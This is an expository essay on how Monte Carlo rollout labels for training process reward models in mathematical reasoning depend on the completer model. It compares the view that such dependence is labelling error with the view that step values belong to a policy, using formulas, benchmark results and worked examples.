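# How Monte Carlo step values depend on the model that completes the solution

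## How Monte Carlo step labels are made

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer. A program can check the answer when the correct one is known, but the steps are harder to check. Since late 2023, many researchers have used a shortcut in which a model finishes a partly written solution several times and they count how often it reaches the correct answer. They label a step good if attempts that start from it tend to succeed, and bad if all of them fail. These are called Monte Carlo step labels because "Monte Carlo" is the statistical term for estimation by repeated random sampling.

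A step's label depends a good deal on which model completes the solution. A strong model can reach the correct answer from steps where a weak model fails, so the same step can get a good label from the strong model and a bad one from the weak model. Some researchers treat this as labelling error, because they hold that a step is right or wrong regardless of what follows, so if two models give it different labels, at least one label must be wrong. Others answer that a chance of success is always a particular model's chance, so a step's value is meaningless unless the model is specified.

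### What a process reward model is for

Researchers make these labels to train process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. The simpler outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and is trained on whether the final answer was right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) argues for scoring steps mainly because step labels carry more information. Most machine-written solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so a reward model learns very little from a label that only marks the solution as wrong. It learns much more from a label showing that the solution went wrong at step four. Outcome scoring also gives full marks to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Once trained, a PRM can pick the best of many candidate solutions or supply a reward after each step while another model learns by reinforcement. Lightman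 and colleagues used theirs to pick solutions. It chose correct answers to 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and clearly beat an outcome model.

All of this needs labelled steps, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. The OpenAI team collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test. The team then kept mixing test questions into the work and removed people whose quality dropped. Human labelling was so expensive that the team used a large PRM instead of human labellers in its controlled experiments.

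Labelling steps by hand is even more difficult when the mathematics is harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, gave them reference solutions, and asked only for the first wrong step in each machine-written solution. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. The team still had to discard about 30% of the solutions. Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, needed about ten minutes per entry and earned 2 US dollars for each. At those rates, labelling the 440,000 solutions in the automatic data set described next would take about 73,000 hours and cost about $880,000. This estimate is rough because the *LSR-Ben* entries are of a different kind.

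### The Math-Shepherd procedure

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled solution steps without human annotators. The paper had circulated since December 2023, and people who build PRMs still start from its method. An August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs, and presents Math-Shepherd as an answer.

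To get solutions to label, Wang and colleagues first trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for one pass over the training problems of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of these models, called generators, and removed duplicates. This left around 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

Builders of PRMs then split each solution into steps, generally at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line for this purpose. Zheng and colleagues found that blank lines mark steps inconsistently. Some solutions had so many that they broke the argument into fragments, while others ran several steps together in one paragraph. The team therefore had a language model re-split every solution before annotators saw it. Most labelling pipelines skip this correction, so their step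 boundaries depend partly on how the solution was formatted.

Each cut defines a prefix, which is the problem plus every step up to and including the one that needs a label. A second model, the completer, continues from the prefix to a final answer, and each continuation is called a rollout. Wang and colleagues used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model that they had fine-tuned on further worked problems, and took N = 8 rollouts from every prefix. A program then compares the eight final answers with the known answer. It doesn't check the steps, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as a success.

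One of the two formulas below converts the counts into labels, which are used to train the PRM. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and acknowledged that this definition introduces some noise compared with actual correctness.

The method needs no human labelers, but it needs a lot of computation. A six-step solution takes 48 rollouts, so 440,000 solutions of that length would take about 21 million. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still cites the computation rollouts require as the reason for seeking another kind of label. Looking only for the first bad step reduces the number of rollouts. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), OmegaPRM does this by binary search. It runs rollouts from the halfway point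 of the solution, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do.

Later teams changed the models more than the method. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had models from Alibaba's Qwen mathematics series write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. They split the solutions at blank lines and again took eight rollouts per step. The generators had either 7 or 72 billion parameters, and a completer of the same size finished each solution. They also deleted every step after the first one labelled 0, because they reasoned that validity no longer means much once an error has occurred.

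### Values, labels and the training loss

Write $s$ for a prefix, $\mu$ for the completer, $\tau$ for a rollout, $a(\tau)$ for the final answer of that rollout and $a^*$ for the correct answer. The step value is the probability that the completer gets there:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\left[a(\tau) = a^*\right]$$

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action and a value is the expected success of a given policy from a given position. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat the language model as the policy, the text so far as the position (the "state"), and the next step as the action. They write $Q$ for the value of taking a step from a state. Adding a given step to a given text always produces the same longer text, so $Q$ equals the value of the prefix that includes the step. One symbol,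 $V^{\mu}(s)$, is therefore enough here.

Nobody observes $V^{\mu}(s)$ directly. What the procedure yields is $N$ final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and there are two common ways of turning them into a label. The soft label is the fraction that are correct:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_j = a^*\right]$$

The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does:

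$$\hat{y}^{\text{hard}}(s) = \max_{j}\ \mathbb{1}\left[a_j = a^*\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $N = 8$ and three successes, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has the same two formulas but writes the sampling policy as an argument of the label. This notation is better because it shows that the label's value depends on the policy.

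The two labels estimate different things. Over repeated sampling the soft label averages out to $V^{\mu}(s)$ exactly. The hard label averages out to the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent tries:

$$\Pr\left[\hat{y}^{\text{hard}}(s) = 1\right] = 1 - \left(1 - V^{\mu}(s)\right)^{N}$$

This is at least as large as the step value and depends on $N$ as well as on the completer.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo labels to reasoning about software tests, uses a different threshold. It counts a step as good if its score is high enough relative to the previous step's score. For a first step, or one that follows a prefix with a score of zero, the cut-off is a success rate of one half. In a manual check of 450 step labels, 46 (about 10%) were corrected.

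Training then fits the PRM's scores to the labels. For a solution with $K$ steps, labels $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and PRM scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ between 0 and 1, the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i)\,\right]$$

(The formula in the Math-Shepherd paper omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake.) For a single step, the loss is smallest when $r_i = y_i$. Across many steps that the PRM cannot distinguish, it is smallest when the score equals their average label. Training on soft labels therefore moves the PRM's scores towards $V^{\mu}$, so they reflect the completer's abilities as well as whatever information the labels contain about the mathematics.

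Papers also differ in how they train on these labels. Wang and colleagues used hard labels, largely for convenience, because the PRM could then be an ordinary language model that predicts one of two marker words, for "has potential" and "no potential". *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the soft label as the target probability in the cross-entropy loss. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

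### Two completers, one pair of steps

In this invented example, a problem has two possible first steps, one right and one wrong. A strong completer reaches the correct answer with probability 0.9 after the right step. After the wrong step it reaches it with probability 0.4, because it often corrects the error. A weak completer succeeds with probability 0.1 after the right step and never after the wrong one. With eight rollouts per prefix, the labels are as follows.

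| Completer | Step | Step value | Expected successes in 8 rollouts | Chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Right | 0.9 | 7.2 | above 0.999 |
| Strong | Wrong | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Weak | Right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Weak | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the wrong step gets a higher soft label from the strong completer than the right step gets from the weak one. With the strong completer, both steps get a positive hard label nearly every time. With the weak completer, the wrong step always gets a negative hard label, but the right step also gets one 43% of the time.

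The gap between the completers does not come from sampling error. With a million rollouts from each prefix, the soft labels would settle at 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, each an accurate estimate for its own completer and prefix. More rollouts make each estimate more precise but do not close the gap, though they do change the hard labels, which depend on N. The two completers' values match only in their order, with the right step above the wrong one.

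Suppose a PRM is trained on an equal mix of the two sets of soft labels. If nothing in the text indicates which completer produced which label, the PRM's best scores are 0.5 for the right step and 0.2 for the wrong one, and neither completer has those values. Real data sets do pool completers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, pooled two sizes of model, although the style of a solution may give the PRM a hint of which one finished it.

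### Best-of-N, ProcessBench and PRM800K

To compare sets of labels, researchers train a PRM on each and test the PRMs. The older test is best-of-N. A generator writes N solutions to each test problem, the PRM picks the one with the highest score, and a program grades its answer. To get one score per solution, researchers combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, as Zhang and colleagues did later, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest. The baseline is majority vote, which picks the most common final answer among the N and needs no reward model. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, Wang and colleagues got 39.4% on a MATH sample by majority vote, 40.4% with an outcome reward model and 44.5% with their PRM.

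A PRM's score also has a ceiling, because a PRM cannot pick a correct answer that the generator never wrote. In the best-of-8 test that Zhang and colleagues ran over seven benchmarks, majority vote averaged 66.2% and the ceiling averaged 74.7%, so a PRM could beat majority vote by at most 8.5 points. On GSM8K alone, the maximum gain was 1.4 points, so small differences between PRMs there are weak evidence that one is better.

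Best-of-N grades only the final answer, so a PRM that gives high scores to bad reasoning can still do well on it. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve generators to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, with the human annotations described earlier. A PRM gives scores, so its users have to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. Where Zheng and colleagues needed a cut-off, they used the one that worked best on the GSM8K part. The annotations also confirm that a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those for GSM8K had an error in the steps, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

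The ProcessBench score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If $a$ is the accuracy on erroneous solutions (where only the exact first wrong step counts) and $b$ the accuracy on correct ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is closer to the lower of the two than the plain average is. A PRM that marks every step as correct has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, so it scores 0. One with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 30% on erroneous ones scores 45, although the plain average is 60.

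Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the human annotations may be wrong, particularly on the olympiad-level problems. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives its labels from a formal proof checker, notes that ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it damages the solution. A PRM that has learned to flag the first unjustified step will therefore often flag an error too early by the benchmark's rules. This could explain much of LeanPRM's shortfall on ProcessBench, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

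PRM800K is the set of human labels from the OpenAI project. After filtering, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Researchers mostly use it for comparison with Monte Carlo labels, training the same base model once on each and comparing the two PRMs. A step is labelled neutral if it is correct and reasonable, positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Zheng and colleagues, like many users, merge positive and neutral into "correct". Labelling nearly always stops at the first negative step.

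The solutions in PRM800K are an unusual sample because they all come from one generator built on GPT-4, and the team deliberately chose wrong answers that their current PRM scored highly. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Wang and colleagues' automatic labels gave better best-of-N results on MATH than PRM800K. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data, and partly to PRM800K's reliance on that one generator, since the solutions they were ranking came from LLaMA models.

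## The view that dependence on the completer is labelling error

Many researchers who build PRMs treat disagreement between completers as noise and try to remove it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, Xie, Xu and colleagues give the bluntest version of the reason. Step correctness is "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory", they write, so it should not change with the policy. Zhang and colleagues had made much the same case a year earlier. The argument goes like this:

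1. Whether a step is correct depends on the problem and the steps before it, and on nothing that happens afterwards.
2. A PRM should score steps by whether they are correct, so its training labels should record correctness.
3. Rollouts from the same prefix can give a good label with one completer and a bad label with another.
4. A step cannot be both correct and incorrect, so at least one of those labels is wrong.

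Nobody disputes that completers can disagree, and the conclusion follows if the labels are claims about correctness. The argument therefore depends on two assumptions, that a step's correctness is independent of what comes later and that a PRM should measure correctness. Someone who rejects the second assumption can accept two different labels for one step without calling either a mistake.

Agreement between completers doesn't make a label right either. If two strong completers recover from a wrong step, both will label it good.

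### Judging a step and predicting success

To support the claim about what a PRM should measure, Zhang and colleagues distinguish PRMs from value models. A PRM judges whether the current step is correct, and a step is either right or wrong. A value model predicts how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. In their view, training a PRM on rollout labels is in effect training a value model.

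A correct step can have a low value. Suppose a solution to an olympiad problem begins by correctly proving that n must be odd. A PRM should give that step full marks, but a value model might give it 0.05 because most of the difficult work remains.

The distinction also affects how to combine step scores in best-of-N. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each score instead predicts whether the solution will reach the correct final answer, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. A solution with four steps, each scored 0.5, gets a product of about 0.06 even though its predicted chance of success stayed at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues argue for using the last step's score when the PRM is trained on rollouts.

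Scoring only the last step raised best-of-8 accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points for each of four PRMs trained on rollout labels. For a PRM trained on human labels, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is too little to mean much. The gains fit the idea that the PRMs trained on rollout labels had learned to predict success. But they could also arise because the last step usually contains the final answer, so a PRM that scores only that step is close to an outcome reward model.

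Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, make the same distinction between a completer's potential and a step's correctness, and they name the two ways rollouts can misidentify the first wrong step. Let $t_{\text{true}}$ be the first wrong step according to human annotators, and $t_{\text{pred}}$ the first step from which every rollout fails. Either is infinite if there is no such step.

- Under-estimation is $t_{\text{pred}} < t_{\text{true}}$. The completer failed even though every step so far was correct.
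- Over-estimation is $t_{\text{pred}} > t_{\text{true}}$. The completer recovered from the first error, so the label turns bad too late or never.

Ding and colleagues imagine a "golden annotator" whose judgement would be the true label, and they want corrected scores to be the same however strong the completer is. A perfect problem-solver could not be this annotator, because it would notice a wrong step, fix it and still reach the right answer, so it would label every step good. Stronger completers can therefore eliminate under-estimation while making over-estimation worse. The golden annotator has to be either a judge or a completer that makes no mistakes of its own and never questions earlier steps. Even that completer would pass a wrong step that did not affect the answer.

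This is probably the best argument for the view. If the goal is to label steps by correctness, improving the completer will not achieve it. The measurements so far are consistent with that. Across seven completers, Xie and colleagues found that hard labels matched human labels on only about 61% to 67% of steps in a PRM800K test set.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Over-estimation requires models to reach correct answers through incorrect steps, and they often do. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in four collections, then checked by hand the steps in a random sample of the solutions with correct final answers. They found errors in the steps of 5.1% of the sampled solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. The twelve generators in ProcessBench show a similar rise with problem difficulty.

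In each of these solutions, the model made a wrong step and still reached the right answer, as a completer does when its rollout from a wrong step succeeds. One such success is enough for a hard label to mislabel the step as good. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds and the step is labelled good.

The percentages give the share of flawed solutions among those that reached the correct answer. The label on a wrong step depends on how often rollouts from that step reach the correct answer, so the rate of label errors could differ a good deal from these percentages.

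Zhang and colleagues also tested whether trained PRMs can catch such cases. They counted how often each PRM found the first error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on their own rollout labels averaged 22.2%, one trained on a language model's judgements 26.2%, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels 38.2%. These averages give equal weight to the four problem collections, but GSM8K supplied only seven of the 521 solutions, so a single GSM8K solution can change a PRM's average by 3.6 points. That is nearly the whole gap between the first two PRMs. The 12-point lead of the PRM trained on human labels is harder to attribute to a few solutions.

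### Rollouts, a judge model and human labels

The main evidence that rollout labels are worse comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared label sources. For one set of labels, they had a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and judge which steps were correct. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on each set.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1, average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
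|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| 72B judge | the same 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 others | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The fairest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The judge's labels did better by 6.4 points on average. But the models still differed as well as the methods, since the completers were mathematics models and some had only 7 billion parameters.

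The average also combines opposite results, with rollout labels 13 points ahead on GSM8K and about 20 points behind on OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. Under-estimation would produce this pattern. A completer rarely fails from a correct step on easy problems, so its labels there mostly match whether the step is correct. It often fails from correct steps on hard problems, and the PRM learns to reject those steps.

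The human labels did best with less than a third as many solutions, so the amount of data cannot explain their lead. The choice of solutions might explain it, because PRM800K's deliberately chosen wrong answers may be unusually good for training a model to find errors, however they are labelled. A cleaner test would run rollouts on the PRM800K solutions, train separately on the human and rollout labels, and compare the results.

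A larger difficulty is that ProcessBench measures correctness, which the judge and the PRM800K labellers were also assessing. A PRM that perfectly predicted a completer's success would still lose points whenever the completer failed from a correct step or recovered from a wrong one. The comparison is good evidence that rollout labels are a poor substitute for correctness, but it can't show that a PRM should measure correctness.

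On best-of-8 the order reverses, with rollouts first and human labels last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, because a PRM that rightly marks down a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets no credit for doing so and may lose some. That is plausible, but the three scores are within one point of each other and all below the 66.2% of majority vote, so there is little to explain.

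More recent work still finds that annotated steps matter for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and its strongest competitor on that benchmark was trained with large-scale step supervision.

### Correctness without a completer

If correctness is a fact about the step, it should be possible to define it without mentioning any policy. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does so by calling a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined, so the paper assigns correctness to whole prefixes. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, whereas a step value can rise again after an error.

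*LeanPRM* produced step labels without rollouts. A language model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. *LeanPRM* labelled the first step that Lean rejected, and every step after it, as incorrect. A second model call screened out failures that came only from the formal syntax. This gave 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels beat the same model trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 against 83.0.

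However, labels made without a completer can also be wrong about correctness. The LeanPRM team had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels, and it found no mistake in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. After the team dropped the kinds of failure that were mostly about formalisation, the auditor still judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound in the two largest kinds that remained. Most of these were correct steps with a faulty Lean translation.

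Researchers also disagree about what counts as correct. LeanPRM and ProcessBench, for instance, treat missing justifications differently. Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a prefix that contains a mistake stays wrong even after the solution corrects it, but the labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025) lets a step that corrects an earlier mistake count as good. Trained annotators also disagree. Among the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators agreed on the location of the error only 47.8% of the time.

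Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that disagreement among annotators may show only that errors are hard to find. They can add that although a label depends on the convention used, once that convention is fixed, the label is the same whichever model would have finished the solution. I think this reply would be stronger if papers stated their convention, because "intrinsic" correctness means correctness under a particular set of rules.

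### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A harder case for the view is a step that is correct but useless. Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 7 to the power of 100, and a solution starts multiplying sevens together one at a time, getting every product right. A weak completer keeps multiplying until it makes a mistake, so all eight rollouts fail and the step is labelled bad. A stronger one uses the fact that the last digits repeat and solves the problem. On this view, the weak completer's label is an underestimate. Yet somebody choosing which partial solution to continue might well want the step to score low.

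PRM builders have not settled how to treat such steps. Lightman and colleagues let labellers call a poor but valid suggestion neutral, so that the researchers could decide later whether to count neutral as good or bad. Under the VersaPRM prompt, a step that heads in the wrong direction is acceptable as long as the approach is logical. *PRMBench* (2025) treats redundancy as a flaw, and includes test cases made by inserting correct steps that the solution does not need.

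The natural reply is that correctness and usefulness are separate properties and should be scored separately. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) does this by sorting steps into correct and helpful, correct without making progress, and incorrect, then computing one score for validity and another for redundancy. Under this approach, the sevens can be fully valid and still score badly for usefulness.

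Some kinds of progress can be defined without a completer. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on logical reasoning, counts a valid step as novel if it is not a tautology, does not restate a premise and does not already follow from the accepted steps. An automated solver can check this. But novelty does not fully capture usefulness. A new deduction may be a dead end, and once the accepted steps logically imply the solution, spelling it out does not count as novel even if the reader needs it.

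Whether a valid, novel step is also promising seems to depend on which model has to continue from it. Supporters of the view can accept this and still maintain that a PRM should be used to find mistakes and a value model to estimate promise.

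## The view that a step value belongs to a policy

Other researchers think two completers can disagree without either being wrong, because two models can have different chances of success from the same prefix, just as two chess players can from the same position. On this view, a rollout label misleads only if someone reads it as another model's chance of success or as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

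The Math-Shepherd method already came close to this view. Wang and colleagues defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They took this definition from Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a move in a game by playing on from it many times. They argued that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. They didn't specify which model would be completing the solution, but in practice it was LLemma-7B.

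### What the rollout fraction estimates

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, set out the formal version. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, so the expected total reward from a prefix is the step value $V^{\mu}(s)$. It is also an average over the steps that the completer might write next:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \sum_{a} \mu(a \mid s)\, V^{\mu}(s, a)$$

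Here $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the completer writes step $a$, and $(s, a)$ is the prefix with that step added. Suppose only two next steps are possible, one that always leads to the right answer and one that never does. The correct value of the prefix is then 0.8 for a completer that picks the good step 80% of the time, and 0.3 for one that picks it 30% of the time.

A policy includes the sampling settings and the instructions as well as the model's weights, because all of them affect $\mu(a \mid s)$. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave models partial solutions written by other models. It found that the benefit depended on the receiving model's competence and on whether that model could keep reasoning or had to answer at once. On AIME (a mathematics competition) and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles), models that had to answer at once did poorly until they had seen much more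 of the solution.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the number of successes in $N$ independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution with success probability $V^{\mu}(s)$. The soft label has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate from the same $N$ results. They conclude that the estimation error comes from variance, not bias. This is compatible with the finding by Xie and colleagues that rollout labels often disagree with human ones, because an unbiased estimate of a completer's success can be a badly biased estimate of the step's correctness.

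The definition also avoids disputes over what counts as a correct step, because it requires only a named policy and a way to check the final answer.

Some papers define a step's value without naming a policy. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a step's quality as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far, rather than giving each step an isolated correctness label. Their PRM learns this probability from success counts. But their formula does not include the model that completes the solution, so strictly speaking the probability has no definite value until someone chooses that model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) includes the language model in its definition.

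*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) goes further and gives the completer and the policy that later uses the scores separate symbols. If $r(s)$ is the PRM's score, $\mu$ the completer and $\pi$ the later policy, then

$$r(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \left[r(s) - V^{\mu}(s)\right] + \left[V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the completer's success. The second is the difference between the two policies, and it remains even if the PRM predicts the completer perfectly.

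The same arithmetic applies if we replace $V^{\pi}(s)$ with the correctness of the prefix, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second bracket then measures how far the completer's success rate is from that value.

### When two policies prefer different prefixes

Two completers can assign different values to every prefix and still put the prefixes in the same order. If the order were always the same, the choice of completer would matter much less for picking solutions, because ranking candidates requires only their order, as *Know What You Don't Know* points out.

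Different models may rank the same prefixes differently, though. In an invented example, two prefixes contain only correct steps. Prefix A has reduced the problem to a form that a short argument can finish, if the model finds the trick. Prefix B has started a longer but routine calculation.

| Policy that continues | Value of A | Value of B | Better prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
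| Weak | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

A policy-free label gives each prefix one score, whichever policy continues from it, so it cannot guide two policies to their better prefix when that prefix differs between them. Suppose a strong policy succeeds 90% of the time from prefix A and 70% from prefix B, while a weak policy succeeds 10% of the time from A and 40% from B. Scoring A higher leads the weak policy to its worse prefix, and scoring B higher does the same to the strong policy. Averaging the two policies' values gives 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B, which favours B and so suits only the weak policy. Correctness labels score the two prefixes equally, and breaking the tie at random gives an average success rate of 80% for the strong policy and 25% for the weak one.

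There is some evidence that a prefix can be worth far more to one model than to another, though how often such reversals happen is a separate question. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a case with models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The problem is to find the minimum of $|z - 1 - i|$, rounded to an integer, over complex numbers $z$ for which $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary. Both models correctly worked out that $z$ lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The larger model then identified the point $1 + i$ as inside the circle and subtracted the point's distance from the origin, $\sqrt{2}$, from the radius to get $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$. The smaller one switched to a trigonometric substitution and went wrong in the algebra.

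The paper puts the value of this shared opening near 0 for the smaller model and near 1 for the larger one. These figures are illustrative, because for this case the paper describes one solution from each model and gives no success counts. The two openings were nearly identical, so a value model given only the text would have had little basis for telling which model wrote which. The case is still a counterexample to a reasonable defence of policy-free values, which is that the text of a partial solution reveals how capable its writer is.

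A step's value may depend on more than the strength of the model that completes the solution. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), models generally did worse when they continued a solution by a model from another family. Given the first quarter of a solution by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse on the paper's relative measure than a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model (0.32 against 0.37). A reversal would require two models to rank the same two prefixes differently, and neither this result nor the complex-number case shows that.

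### Why the dependence vanishes at the final answer

The completer stops mattering once the solution is finished. Suppose the prefix $s$ ends with a final answer $a(s)$ and nothing can follow it. The only possible rollout is an empty one, and its answer is $a(s)$, so for every completer $\mu$

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \mathbb{1}\left[a(s) = a^*\right]$$

A step that states the answer has a value of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This assumes that the answer is final. Some models state an answer, check it and then change it, and for them the value depends on the model until the solution ends.

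Before the end, the gap between two completers $\mu$ and $\nu$ has an upper limit:

$$\left|V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\nu}(s)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}\left(\mu(\cdot \mid s),\, \nu(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two completers give to any set of continuations. The continuations that reach the correct answer are one such set, so the difference in value cannot exceed TV. If two completers finish the solution in nearly the same way, their values must therefore be close. The difference in value may not shrink steadily as the solution gets longer, because a step can commit both completers to an approach that only one of them can carry out.

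Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs gave a large share of solutions their lowest step score on the step with the final answer. They took this as a sign that the PRMs had drifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. The pattern could also arise because the value of any solution with a wrong answer ends at 0 and can't be lower at an earlier step. A PRM that predicted values perfectly would therefore give every such solution its lowest score, or its joint lowest, on the last step.

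### The objection from finished solutions

The policy-relative view is hard to apply to solutions that are already complete. No model is going to continue a finished solution, so it is unclear which model's chance of success the score for step three should represent. The generator is an obvious candidate, but it has already written the remaining steps. A reader who wants to know where the argument goes wrong needs to know whether each step is correct, and a forecast of how some other model would do is at best indirect evidence of that.

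One partial reply is that a forecast is a natural output for a typical PRM. Li and colleagues note that such a model reads from left to right, so it scores step three without access to step four, even if step four exists. However, this explains a limitation of the PRM and gives the reader no reason to want a forecast. A judge model can read the whole solution before it assesses any step.

The better reply is that checking finished solutions is only one use of a PRM, and other uses do need a forecast. A search program, for example, must decide which of several unfinished solutions to continue. If it picks one prefix and returns one completion, its chance of being right is the value of that prefix under the policy that completes it. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore calls this value the optimal score for such a search. It adds that the rule changes when the search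 combines many completions, for example by a vote. The worth of another completion then depends on those already collected, so even the value under the completing policy is no longer the exact score.

Reinforcement learning needs a forecast too, because it reinforces steps that lead to better results than the policy would otherwise get. *TPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, derives how one step $a$ changes a policy's chance of success. For a value strictly between 0 and 1,

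$$\frac{V^{\pi}(s,a)}{1 - V^{\pi}(s,a)} = \frac{V^{\pi}(s)}{1 - V^{\pi}(s)} \times \frac{\Pr_{\pi}(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\Pr_{\pi}(a \mid s, \text{failure})}$$

The last fraction compares how often the policy takes the step in attempts that succeed and in attempts that fail. If the policy has an even chance of success, and the step appears in 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Further training changes these frequencies, so the same step can gain or lose value. This is why a conventional value model has to keep learning alongside the policy. *V0* tries to avoid this retraining by giving the value model a record of the policy's past successes and failures, though that model forecasts only from the start of a problem.

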